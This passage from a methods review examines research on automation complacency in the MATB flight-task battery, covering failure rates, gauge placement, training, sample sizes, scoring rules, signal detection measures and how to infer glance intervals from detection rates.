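| Automation failures | Exactly 2 or 7 per block | Random failures make constant reliability variable |
| Time to respond | 10 seconds | The original MATB's default of 20 seconds turns some misses into late detections |
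| Signal for a catch | Red light, reset in 4 seconds | Without the light, participants cannot tell slow automation from failed automation |
| Signal for a miss | None, and the green light stays on | Any change on screen tells participants when to look |
| Keys during a catch | Disabled | Participants get credit for failures that never happened |
| Practice | 10 minutes by hand, with feedback | Too little leaves people still learning the tasks; too much may make the manual work too easy |
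| Instructions | Focus on the manual tasks, supervise the automation | Asking for equal attention probably improves monitoring |
| Session | Three blocks without a break | A pause for a questionnaire may restore attention |
| Last two blocks | Automation off, in the Navy version | Averaging them with the others mixes manual monitoring with supervision |

The effect of practice is the hardest of these to predict. In the other experiment in the Navy report, participants monitored the gauges by hand, and did so more accurately when software took over the tracking. That advantage faded over four rounds, which suggests that tracking interferes less with monitoring once people are used to it. A laboratory that trains its participants for an hour might find less complacency than one that trains them for ten minutes. But the gap between constant and variable reliability widened during two hours of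 work. Reporting detection separately for each block lets readers see whether the gap grew or shrank with practice.

The breaks between sessions also need a fixed length. A participant who does all four sessions in one afternoon is likely to be more tired by the end than one who comes back on another day, and will have a fresher memory of how the automation behaved. If the breaks differ between groups, the researcher cannot separate the effect of the schedule from that of the automation.

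## Changing the failures, the display, the training or the automated task

In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, every ten-minute block contained at least two automation failures, the gauges were away from the center of the screen, and software ran only the system monitoring task. Participants had practiced all the tasks together by hand for about ten minutes. Later researchers changed each of these conditions. Monitoring got worse when failures were rarer, and neither moving the gauges nor lengthening the practice prevented misses. The most promising remedy was to return the gauges to manual control for one block in the middle of the experiment.

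### Making failures rarer

Real aircraft systems fail far less often than the automation in the 1993 experiment. If the number of malfunctions stays fixed, reliability determines how many failures a participant faces:

automation failures = malfunctions × (1 − reliability ÷ 100)

The table below assumes the standard rate of 16 malfunctions per ten-minute block.

| Automation reliability | Average time between automation failures |
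|---|---|
| 56.25% | 86 seconds |
| 87.5% | 5 minutes |
| 97.9% | 30 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10.4 hours |

With 99.9% reliable automation, a participant would work for more than ten hours, on average, before meeting one failure. Researchers can more practically script a single failure in a short session. Until it happens, participants have seen the automation catch everything, so they cannot tell whether it is 98% or 99.9% reliable.

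In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail just once in each 30-minute session, either early or late. They tested people supervising only the gauges, supervising the gauges while doing the manual tasks, and doing a simple vigilance task, which only requires watching for a rare signal. People were more likely to miss the failure when they also had manual tasks to do, especially if it came late.

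Nobody had seen the automation fail earlier in the session, so poor monitoring does not depend on having learned how often it fails. The vigilance task is a useful comparison because people get worse at watching for rare signals over time even without automation. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell whether a miss late in the session is due to that general decline or to trust in the software.

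Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic conditions. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also worsened as participants gained experience with the system, and was worst on the displays that took the most thought to check.

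In the battery, a malfunction is just a pointer in the wrong place, but many real failures are harder to recognize. An altitude reading, for example, may look normal by itself and be wrong only for that stage of the flight. If detection drops as displays get harder to check, results from the gauges could underestimate how often people miss failures of that kind.

Bailey and Scerbo also measured trust. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, but poor monitoring could also have raised trust. Suppose the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions. A participant who notices both failures knows that the software is fallible, while one who misses both has seen it work perfectly and has good reason to trust it. A single-failure design can separate these explanations if participants rate their trust shortly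 before the failure. By then they have all seen the same flawless record, so a missed failure cannot have raised anyone's rating. However, asking participants about trust may make them more watchful.

Some differences in trust may exist before the experiment starts. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) found that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were poorer monitors overall. This agrees with the modest correlation Singh found in 1993 with the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. Bailey's dissertation appears to describe the same two studies as the 2007 article, so a review should count those studies only once.

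### Comparing levels of reliability

In the 1992 Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in failure detection between automation with a constant reliability of 56.25% and automation with a constant reliability of 87.5%. Later evidence suggests that the level of reliability does matter and that their groups were too small to show it. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied reliability in 1993 and found that people detected more failures when it was lower, but even at low reliability they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

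Participants with quite unreliable software still monitored less well than people who did the same task manually, which counts against the idea that people ignore automation only when it is nearly perfect. One possible reason is that the software's successes reduce how often a person has to act, even when it fails regularly. Another is the standard procedure's instruction to concentrate on the manual tasks, which applies at every level of reliability.

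Singh, Tiwari and Singh also found an effect of reliability in a larger experiment. They tested 120 non-pilots using automation whose reliability stayed constant at a low, moderate or high level, and high reliability increased complacency. If the groups were equal in size, each had 40 people, compared with about six in the Navy report.

None of this shows that reliability itself is the cause. When the number of malfunctions is fixed, less reliable automation also gives people more failures to find, which can improve detection by itself. A researcher could hold the number of failures at two per block by scripting 16 malfunctions at 87.5% reliability and only four at 50%, but the red light that marks each catch would then come on 14 times at the higher reliability and twice at the lower. No script can hold malfunctions, failures and catches constant while reliability changes, so the best solution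 is probably to run both comparisons, one with malfunctions fixed and one with failures fixed. If detection is worse at high reliability in both, a difference in the number of failures cannot be the whole explanation.

### Moving the gauges

Participants may miss failures simply because the gauges are in a corner and their eyes are on the tracking target. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested this by putting the automated gauges in the center of the screen. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand over four 30-minute sessions on two days. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. In both groups, the automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes.

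As when the gauges were in the corner, people monitored poorly if the automation's reliability was constant but not if it varied. Singh and colleagues found no sign that either group had improved on one task by neglecting another, or had traded speed for accuracy. They concluded that moving the automated task to the center cannot prevent these monitoring failures.

The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not rule out an effect of position, because everyone had the gauges in the center and there was no direct comparison with people who had them in the corner. If central gauges raised the detection rate under constant reliability from 33% to 50%, that would be a valuable improvement, but the group would still be well behind one that detected 80%. Measuring the benefit of central gauges would take at least four groups, one for each combination of position and type of reliability.

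The 1997 design also lacked the constant low-reliability group that, in 1993, had kept the average number of failures equal between the constant and variable conditions. If each block again contained 16 malfunctions, the constant group faced 20 automation failures in the first ten blocks and the variable group faced 45. This may explain some of the difference between the groups.

Duley and colleagues tried a more extreme layout in 1997, with the gauges laid over the tracking task, and people with constant automation still missed failures. This is hard to explain by where people look alone, because the overlay should then have removed most of the misses. A participant who spends 60% of the time looking at the target is looking away from gauges in the corner for all of that time, but is looking at or near them when they are laid over the task.

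The more likely explanation is that people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Someone steering the target needs to know its distance from the center and may pay no attention to a pointer right next to it. An eye tracker would record a look at the gauges even though the person had not checked them. In a 2008 review of their own and related work, *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, Singh, Singh and colleagues likewise attributed the misses to a failure of attention rather than to how people scan the screen.

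Gaze may still explain part of the result. People see fine detail only in a small area around where they are looking, which cannot hold all four gauges at once. A person's eyes could also pass over every gauge many times while following the target, without staying on any long enough to recognize a shifted pointer. Overlapping displays might also make the pointers harder to see. An experimenter can check this by having another group monitor the same overlaid gauges by hand while tracking. If that group catches nearly every shifted pointer, the pointers are visible enough.

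### Giving a missed malfunction consequences

In the standard battery, a missed malfunction has no effect on anything else, so a participant could reasonably treat the gauges as the least important task. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a version of MATB-II that links the gauges and lights to other tasks. Participants learned that the four gauges showed the power supply to four of the fuel pumps, and that an abnormal reading would make a pump fail temporarily. The two lights represented the primary and backup flight computers. If both failed in succession, the autopilot would disengage and the participant would have to steer.

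The study aimed to use physiological responses to predict how well people understood the situation, but the same links would be useful in a complacency study. If the links improved detection, the standard battery's low detection rates would partly reflect how little it matters there if a participant misses a gauge failure. The links also complicate scoring, because participants can infer from a pump failure that something was wrong with its gauge, so a late key press may be a response to the pump. Delaying the pump failure until after the gauge times out would separate responses to the gauge from responses to the pump.

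### Longer practice and feedback

Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman tested whether people miss failures because they are still learning the manual tasks. They gave participants either 30 or 60 minutes of manual practice before the automation started. According to the 2008 review by Singh and colleagues, the longer practice did not reduce complacency, and detection was again worse with constant than with variable reliability.

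The review also summarizes three later experiments from 2005. They used the same three tasks and tested different kinds of preparation.

| What changed | Effect on detecting automation failures |
|---|---|
| Short or long manual practice | Slightly higher detection after long practice, but not significant |
| Short or long practice with the automation | No effect of practice, but a significant effect of reliability |
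| Feedback that participants had succeeded or failed | No overall effect, though the effect of feedback varied by session |

In the first of these experiments, detection fell significantly from session to session and from block to block, whichever training participants had received. This fits Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring declines with experience. Yet extra practice with the automation beforehand made no difference, possibly because most of the harm happens early. In 1993 the gap between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes, so people with 30 minutes of automation practice may already have had most of the experience that makes monitoring worse.

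These results do not show whether extending practice from 10 to 30 minutes would help, because even the shorter practice lasted 30 minutes, three times as long as in the standard procedure. A difference that is not significant may also be real but too small for the experiment to detect. According to the body of the review, long manual training reduced workload in the 2005 experiment, but according to the abstract, there was no benefit for either monitoring or workload.

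The feedback experiment was also a limited test. Telling people that they did well or badly may change how they feel about the task without showing them what to do differently. Participants reported less effort after success feedback, which is undesirable in people who are missing failures. Feedback might be more useful if it showed participants which failures they missed and when, because most of them have no other way to find out.

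### Training people to divide their attention

Ordinary practice improves steering and fuel management, but it may not teach people how much attention they can take from each task. Variable-priority training is meant to teach this by having participants practice the same tasks several times, emphasizing a different one each time, so that they learn what happens to the others. Metzger and colleagues applied this method to automation complacency in 2000. A replication would need a comparison group with the same total practice but fixed priorities, so that any benefit can be attributed to the changing priorities.

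Telling people which task matters most may not be enough. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, note that several earlier studies relied on verbal instructions and found little effect. They instead gave each of 40 students a target for tracking error based on the student's own practice score. Students told to prioritize tracking had to beat their average error by one standard deviation, while the "equal priority" group aimed for one standard deviation worse. A student with an average error of 30 pixels and a standard deviation of 5 would aim for 25 in the first group and 35 in the second.

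The students tracked at two levels of difficulty, with the target moving at 0.06 or 0.12 cycles per second, while a warning system helped them monitor the gauges. Harder tracking lowered students' trust in what the warning system did, but only in the equal-priority group and not in the tracking-priority group.

Sato and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under high load looked at the gauges less and trusted the warning system less. Sato and colleagues suggest that busy people see too little of the system's behavior to judge it well. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, by contrast, poor monitoring went with high trust. These findings are compatible, since people can neglect a display either because they trust the automation or because they have no time. Time spent looking at the gauges is therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they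 trust the software.

### Returning the gauges to manual control

Researchers can also have participants do the automated task themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that participants monitored the automation better afterward. The 2008 review describes the procedure, based on the same team's 1993 account. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5%. After 40 minutes with automated gauges, one group monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes, and the software then took over again for the remaining four blocks. A second group took the gauges back only if average detection in the first 40 minutes was below 55%. A tone and an on-screen message announced the change 30 seconds in advance.

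The three groups detected failures at similar rates before the change. Afterwards, detection improved with both methods of returning the gauges. Fatigue therefore probably doesn't explain all of the earlier misses, since a tired person would not usually improve after ten minutes of extra work. The improvement also suggests that a person who has stopped checking the automation can start again without any change in its reliability.

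It is less clear which part of the manual block helped. At the standard rate, participants would handle 16 malfunctions in those ten minutes, compared with eight automation failures in the previous 40 minutes. They might have become better at recognizing a shifted pointer, or realized how often malfunctions occurred. The warning tone and the break in routine could also have made them more alert. A group that received the tone and message but kept the automation would help separate these possibilities.

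At 87.5% reliability, a participant faces about eight failures in 40 minutes, so under the 55% rule, someone who detects four or fewer qualifies for the manual block. People with unusually low scores tend to do better next time even without help, because some of them were unlucky the first time. The fair comparison is therefore between everyone assigned to the adaptive group, including those who never received the manual block, and everyone assigned to uninterrupted automation.

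### Automating a different task

Most complacency studies automate the gauges, but the first experiment in the Navy report by Parasuraman and colleagues compared automating each of the three tasks. It had 24 young adults in four groups of six. Three groups did all the tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, then did everything by hand for another ten. The automated task was tracking for one group, monitoring for another and fuel management for the third. The fourth group followed the same schedule but spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time task. Each group went through the sequence four times.

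While a task was automated, the software occasionally made small errors. The experimenters asked participants to note these errors and report them after the block.

| Automated task | What the software did wrong | Deviations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Let the target drift slowly | 50% |
| System monitoring | Responded late | 40% |
| Fuel management | Switched pumps off late | 25% |

Parasuraman and colleagues considered supervision adequate for tracking and monitoring but less so for the fuel task. The percentages reflect memory as well as detection, because participants could not correct the deviations and had to remember them until the end of the block. Someone might have seen a late pump switch and forgotten it ten minutes later. The experimenters asked about deviations after only some blocks, so that people would not start hunting for errors.

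The deviations also differed in how easy they were to recognize. Participants could see when a target had drifted from the center, but they could tell that a pump had stayed on too long only if they knew when it should have stopped. The lower figure for fuel could therefore come from the deviations rather than from greater trust in the fuel automation. For a fair comparison, researchers would first have people watch each automated task with nothing else to do, and adjust the deviations until people noticed them equally often in each task.

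Automation helped people do better on their other tasks. Tracking improved when software took over monitoring or fuel management (F = 9.15, p < .02), and people responded to the gauges faster when it took over tracking or fuel management (F = 6.03, p < .05). Gauge accuracy also improved, but the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p < .06). Performance did not get significantly worse when participants took an automated task back, which is encouraging for systems that pass work back and forth. However, ten minutes without practice is very short, and groups of six could easily be too small to reveal a moderate decline.

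The gauges suit a study of missed failures because each event has a clear start and a clear correct response. Automated tracking probably makes failures too obvious, since the target soon leaves the rectangle. Fuel automation is better suited to failures that develop gradually, as the fuel failures in AF-MATB do. Miller and colleagues illustrate one in which a tank overfills while its pumps show as off. In a different fuel mode, the experimenter can also hide what the automated pumps are doing, so a study could test whether people supervise better when they can see the software's actions.

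### Warnings, advice and full control

Automation can also differ in how much of a task it takes over. In the standard experiment, the software detects and corrects malfunctions, whereas a warning system only detects them and leaves the participant to act. Navarro and colleagues (2020) compared warnings with full delegation, and Avril and colleagues (2021) compared automation that provides information with automation that acts. If the two kinds of automation don't miss the same malfunctions, such comparisons are hard to interpret, because a difference in results may come from their reliability.

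The type of error also matters. The warning system used by Sato and colleagues gave 40 warnings in each 20-minute block, of which 28 were correct and 12 were false alarms. They describe it as 70% reliable, but it never missed a malfunction, so by the definition used in complacency research its reliability was 100%. A student could check the gauges only after the red signal appeared and still catch every malfunction. The study therefore measured how people handle false warnings, and it provides little evidence about how often they would notice a malfunction without a warning.

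The method is still useful to researchers limited to MATB-II, which cannot automate the gauges. Sato and colleagues used the two lights as the warning system, with green for normal and red for a warning. A researcher could create the missed warnings that a complacency study needs by leaving the green light on during some gauge malfunctions, which requires no change to the program. Participants would still correct every malfunction themselves, so the study would be about warnings rather than full delegation.

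More recently, *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared rule-based automation with two versions based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the best score. Participants used them in MATB-II and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the learned versions generally received the highest ratings, including 4.5 for handling complex tasks and 4.0 for whether participants could rely on it. Participants also thought the learned versions were less likely to malfunction than the rule-based one.

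These ratings do not measure how well people supervised the software. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, higher trust was associated with poorer monitoring, so people might miss failures more often in a version they trust more. Testing this would be harder than with ordinary scripted automation, because learned software may make its own mistakes at unplanned times. One solution is to record the software's actions in advance, choose a stretch without errors, and insert the same scripted failures for every participant.

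### Which findings have been repeated

The difference between constant and variable reliability has the most support. It appeared again with central gauges in 1997 and after longer manual practice, and Bagheri and Jamieson later ran their own replication. But many of the earlier experiments share authors, and some publications may report the same participants. The 2008 review cites a 1994 study of gauge position by Singh, Molloy, Parasuraman and Westerman that could be an earlier account of the 1997 experiment. The design of the 120-person study closely matches that of the 2005 experiment on automation practice, so those two may also overlap.

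Researchers in more than one laboratory have found that people monitor highly reliable automation less well. Bailey and Scerbo found this in Virginia with different displays, and Singh and colleagues found it in India with the standard gauges. Longer practice did not help in several experiments, but these were run by closely connected researchers and mostly compared 30 minutes of practice with 60.

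The other results are less secure. The improvement after a manual block comes from one team, and the comparison of three automated tasks comes from one experiment with six people per group. Variable-priority training and the overlaid gauges also need independent tests. The overlay experiment is probably the most valuable to repeat, because it is the strongest evidence that people miss failures on displays they are already looking at. A new version could add eye tracking to show whether participants looked directly at the shifted pointer, and a group that monitors the same display by hand to show whether participants could have recognized it.

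## How many failures and participants a study needs

Highly reliable automation gives researchers few chances to measure detection. At the standard high reliability, a participant faces two automation failures in each ten-minute block, so the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of failures on average. If every participant had a 33% chance of catching each failure, about 45% of them (0.67 × 0.67) would miss both and score zero in any one block, even though they all monitored equally well.

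Some accounts of the 1993 experiment report that up to half of the constant-reliability group detected nothing in one block. Chance could produce much of this spread, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that half the group had stopped looking. The 33% detection rate pools two levels of reliability, and at that rate the chance of missing every failure in a block with seven is only about 6%. In a group of 12 people split evenly between the two levels, about three would score zero in a typical block. Six or more would score zero by chance in roughly 4% of blocks, but the probability of this happening at least once in ten blocks is about 30%. If detection at high reliability was really below 33%, zeros would be even more common.

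Chance alone is unlikely to explain why a participant scores zero in block after block. Someone with a 33% chance of catching each failure would miss 20 in a row only about once in 3,000 times.

### More failures or more people

The standard error shows how far a participant's score is likely to stray from their true detection rate by chance:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) ÷ n ]

Here p is the true detection rate and n is the number of automation failures. With p at 0.33, the results in percentage points are:

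| | Two failures per block | Seven failures per block |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 33.2 | 17.8 |
| Ten blocks | 10.5 (20 failures) | 5.6 (70 failures) |
| Twelve blocks | 9.6 (24 failures) | 5.1 (84 failures) |

The last row applies only if the automation keeps running throughout, which it did not in the Navy version by Parasuraman and colleagues. The formula also assumes that catching one failure does not affect the chance of catching the next. It may, because a person who has just caught a failure has a reason to watch the automation.

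Adding failures makes each person's score more precise, but it does nothing about the differences between people. Suppose true detection rates average 33% and vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the group's average is then:

| Participants | Failures each | Standard error of the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 10.4 points |
| 12 | 20 | 6.4 points |
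| 12 | 70 | 6.0 points |
| 24 | 20 | 4.5 points |

Increasing the number of failures per person from 2 to 20 makes estimates much more precise, but increasing it from 20 to 70 adds very little. After about 20 failures per person, laboratory time is better spent on recruiting more people. A researcher who counted 20 failures from each of 12 people as 240 independent observations would calculate a standard error of 3.0 points, less than half the correct figure. Researchers can avoid this mistake by averaging each person's scores first or by using a statistical model that allows for differences between people.

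The same assumptions give a rough idea of what past experiments could detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the difference is real. Two groups of 12 are ample for detecting a gap of about 49 points, like the one between constant and variable reliability. The Navy experiment's two constant subgroups probably had six people each, so the true difference between them would have needed to be about 35 points to reach 80% power. Singh, Tiwari and Singh probably had 40 people at each level of reliability. With groups of that size and 20 failures per person, a study could detect a difference of about 14 points.

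Many studies with the battery are small. Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2024), in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, reviewed 19 experiments with a median of 15 participants and a range of 8 to 51. Most of these experiments compared easy and hard conditions, often in the same people, which takes fewer participants than comparing separate groups. Complacency studies usually need separate groups because people who have seen the automation fail often still remember it in the next condition.

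### When the automation fails only once

In a single-failure experiment, each participant contributes one hit or one miss. The table shows how many participants each group needs for 80% power. The first column of results uses the normal approximation, a standard shortcut for comparing two percentages. The second adds a correction that brings the result closer to that of an exact test, which is safer with small groups.

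| Detection rates to tell apart | People per group | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 | 25 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 45 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 103 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 408 |

A laboratory that can recruit 40 people can therefore reliably detect only a very large effect. If it finds no significant difference, it could easily have missed a 20-point effect. Scripting more failures would not solve this problem. After the first failure, participants know that the automation can fail, so the researcher should analyze their responses to later failures separately.

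Response times add limited information because participants who miss the failure don't have one. If half of a group of 20 miss it, the average comes from only ten people, probably the ten most attentive.

### Scoring time-outs, wrong keys and false alarms

In an analysis of response times, a time-out shows only that the person would have taken longer than the limit, if they responded at all. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles such cases properly. It also keeps researchers from reporting an exact median that the data cannot support. If a group catches 33% of failures within 10 seconds, its median response time can only be given as "more than 10 seconds."

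A participant might notice a bad gauge after 9.8 seconds but not press the key until 10.3, after the gauge has reset. A simple scoring program counts this as both a miss and a false alarm, although the participant saw the malfunction. Santiago-Espada and colleagues note that MATB-II writes an entry to its output file when an event expires, so a researcher can look for presses of the same key within a second or so afterward. The failure should still count as a miss, but the late press should be counted separately from false alarms.

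A study also needs a rule for scoring wrong key presses. Parasuraman and colleagues recorded these separately from other errors and found that they were rare. Suppose a participant faces 20 failures, corrects 12, presses only the wrong key for two and does nothing about the other six. The detection rate is 60%, because only corrected failures count as detected, but the participant may have noticed 70%. If someone presses the wrong key and then the right one before the time-out, the failure counts as detected, and the response time runs until the right key is pressed.

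Pontiggia and colleagues give a formula for false alarms that divides the number of incorrect responses by the number of events. This can mislead in a complacency study. If the events are automation failures, one stray key press produces a false alarm rate of 50% in a block with two failures and 14% in a block with seven. The usual count of false alarms per block avoids this problem. In the standard procedure, however, the response keys are active for different lengths of time at different levels of reliability, so the researcher should divide the count by that time.

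Scores that combine speed and accuracy are harder to interpret. For the lights in USAARL MATB, Vogl and colleagues calculate:

monitoring score = 100 × (time-out − response time) ÷ time-out

With a 10-second time-out, a participant who catches every light after 7 seconds scores 30, while one who catches only 40% of them, after 1 second each, averages 36 if misses count as zero. The program reports accuracy separately, and a study of missed failures should use detection as its main measure.

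### Better perception or readier responding

A participant can raise their detection rate by seeing the gauges better or by pressing a key on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates the two by using false alarms as well as hits:

sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person with a higher criterion needs more evidence before responding. Suppose Ana catches 50% of the malfunctions with a false alarm rate of 2%, and Ben catches 84% with a rate of 16%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, so Ben's detection rate is 34 points higher only because he needs less evidence before responding.

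Pontiggia and colleagues recommend these measures for the system monitoring task, but calculating a false alarm rate requires a count of the occasions when the participant should not respond, and the gauges do not provide one. The researcher could divide the block into 10-second windows and count those without a malfunction, but the calculated sensitivity would then depend on the window length. For example, a participant with a 70% hit rate and four false alarms in a block of 16 malfunctions would have a sensitivity of about 1.9 with 10-second windows and about 2.2 with 5-second windows.

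Having few failures also biases estimates of sensitivity. The z value of 0% or 100% is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of failures before calculating the hit rate. A participant who detects every failure then has a hit rate of 83% with two failures and 94% with seven. If the false alarm rates are equal, sensitivity comes out about 0.6 lower in the high-reliability block, which has only two failures, even though detection was perfect in both cases. Pooling each person's blocks before the calculation reduces this bias.

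The method suits tasks with separate occasions to respond. In the radio task, participants should ignore messages for other aircraft, so the false alarm rate is the share of those messages they respond to. An experimenter could adapt the gauge task by freezing the display at set times and asking whether any pointer is out of range, but participants would learn from the questions that the gauges matter. For the ordinary gauge task, it is more honest to report hits and false alarms side by side. If one group detects more failures without making more false alarms, a greater readiness to respond is unlikely to explain the difference.

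Sensitivity does not distinguish eyesight from attention either. A person who rarely looks at the gauges will have low sensitivity even if they can see a shifted pointer clearly.

### Choosing a baseline

A detection rate of 33% means little without a comparison. The researcher can choose among several baselines, which answer different questions.

| Comparison group | What a difference from the automated, multi-task group reflects |
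|---|---|
| Gauges by hand, same manual tasks, all 16 malfunctions | Handing the gauges to software, including having fewer malfunctions to correct |
| Gauges by hand, same manual tasks, only the malfunctions that the automation would miss | The presence of software that corrects other malfunctions |
| Automated gauges, no manual tasks | Competition from tracking and fuel management |
| Gauges by hand, no manual tasks | Automation and competition together |

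Manual control under the same load is the most useful baseline, because it shows what a busy person can do without automation. Its weakness is that people correct 16 malfunctions per block under manual control but only two or seven under automation, and frequent signals are easier to catch. The second group in the table removes that difference. The third, which Parasuraman and colleagues used in their second 1993 experiment, cannot show whether busy people would have missed as many failures without automation.

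A study with all the groups except the second can separate the effects. Suppose the manual tasks lower detection from 98% to 85% when people monitor by hand, and from 96% to 40% when they supervise software. The drop is 13 points in the first case and 56 in the second, so the combination of automation and other work accounts for the 43-point difference. This estimate is less exact when scores are near 100%.

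The Navy experiment used a practice block as its manual baseline. This is a poor way to measure how automation affects detection, because the experimenters did not tell participants to focus on tracking and fuel until after that block. A drop in detection could therefore come from the automation, the new instruction or the passage of time. A separate group that monitors by hand throughout and gets the same instruction would rule out the last two explanations.

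### Practice effects

The tasks differ in how much practice they need. In the Navy-funded tracking test, volunteers who had already tracked for 15 minutes showed no significant change in error over three more 5-minute blocks. Fuel management took longer. In the next experiment, fuel management scores were still improving well into a two-hour session. Monitoring can also improve for hours, as it did in Arnegard's study.

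Most laboratories train people for less time than that. Pontiggia and colleagues found a training session in 13 of their 19 studies, lasting 15 to 40 minutes where the length was clear. They concluded that the literature does not define an optimal length. In one of the studies, participants trained until they averaged about 65% correct on monitoring and the radio, which took around 15 minutes. That is a low standard for a complacency study, because a person who still misses a third of the signals by hand will also miss many under automation, whether or not they are complacent.

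Training to a standard can produce stable averages. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *A Validation of Task Demand Level Training Procedures*, raised the demands on 24 people step by step until they could no longer average 75% across the four tasks. On a second visit, each person did four 10-minute sessions at the highest level they had passed. Performance did not change significantly across the sessions (p values from .217 to .956). But the measure was the percentage of time that monitoring and radio events were demanding a response, and that percentage could stay level while detection of one kind of event changed.

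### Test-retest reliability

A group's average can stay the same even if different people score high each time, because some people's gains can offset others' losses. Little seems to be published on the MATB's test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. Neither Pontiggia and colleagues' review nor the validation study reports a retest correlation for detecting automation failures.

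Other attention tests suggest that the retest correlation could be modest. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* reports retest correlations of .52 for the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people respond to a signal that appears at irregular intervals, and .67 for another test of sustained attention. People also did about half a standard deviation worse on the vigilance task the second time, so repeating a test does not always improve scores.

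With few failures, a study measures each person's detection rate unreliably, even if people don't change between occasions. Under the same assumptions as before (an average detection rate of 33% and a standard deviation of 20 points between people), the expected retest correlation is at most about .18 with one failure per occasion, .31 with two, .82 with 20 and .94 with 70. This matters most for studies of who is prone to complacency. If a questionnaire correlates −.50 with people's true detection rates, a single-failure experiment would find a correlation of only about −.21 on average.

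A laboratory could measure retest reliability by testing people on two days with different scripts of equal difficulty. This would need a fairly large sample, because an observed correlation of .70 has a 95% confidence interval of about .41 to .86 with 24 people and .52 to .82 with 50. Correlating scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered failures requires only one session, but it does not show whether a person who monitors poorly one day will also do so on another.

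## Deciding whether a missed failure shows complacency

A detection rate gives the share of automation failures that people caught, but not the share they should have caught. Someone who is steering a target and managing fuel cannot watch the gauges all the time. If software corrects most malfunctions, checking the gauges only occasionally may be sensible, even though some failures will be missed.

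*Attention and Complacency* (2000), by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, argues that missed failures alone do not show complacency, a point Moray returned to in a 2003 article. They define complacency as looking at a display less often than the best strategy requires, and even the best strategy can miss failures. They also disliked the word, and Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their warning that to call behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor system design.

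The standard instructions strengthen their objection. Participants are told to concentrate on tracking and fuel but also to supervise the software, and the instructions don't specify how much tracking error is acceptable to catch one more failure. A participant who seldom looks at the gauges may just be following the instruction to concentrate on tracking and fuel.

### From a detection rate to a glance interval

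Suppose a malfunction lasts 10 seconds, a participant glances at the gauges every T seconds, and one glance is enough to spot a shifted pointer. If T is longer than 10, some failures begin and end between glances, and the chance of catching one is:

detection rate = 10 ÷ T

In the 1993 study, participants detected 33% of failures under constant reliability, which corresponds to a glance at the gauges every 30 seconds, and 82% under variable reliability, which corresponds to one about every 12 seconds. If each glance takes a second, the constant-reliability group spent two seconds of every minute on the gauges and the variable-reliability group spent five. Three extra glances a minute could therefore account for the whole difference in detection.

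The share of failures caught depends on the time-out as well as the person. Someone who glances every 30 seconds would catch 33% of failures with a 10-second time-out and 67% with the original MATB's default of 20 seconds, without being any more attentive.

These intervals depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Interval for 33% detection | Interval for 82% detection |
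|---|---|---|
| Regular glances, and one is enough | 30 seconds | 12 seconds |
| The same, but pressing the key takes 1 second | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Regular glances, but people recognize a shifted pointer in only 65% of them | 20 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Glances at random times, and one is enough | 25 seconds on average | 6 seconds on average |

The 65% is a rough figure for the original program, where a shifted pointer spends more than a third of its time in positions that a normal pointer also reaches. Random glances are less efficient than regular ones because some come close together, leaving long gaps elsewhere. Real glances are probably neither regular nor random, since people tend to look again sooner at a pointer that was moving fast or was close to a limit.

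Participants may also notice a pointer in peripheral vision, in which case they looked less often than the formula implies. Or they may look at it without taking it in, as people apparently did when Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking task. A group average also hides differences between people. If 40% of a group caught 82% of failures and the rest caught none, the average would be 33%. The formula would then imply a glance every 30 seconds, although nobody glanced at that rate.

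### Which interval is right

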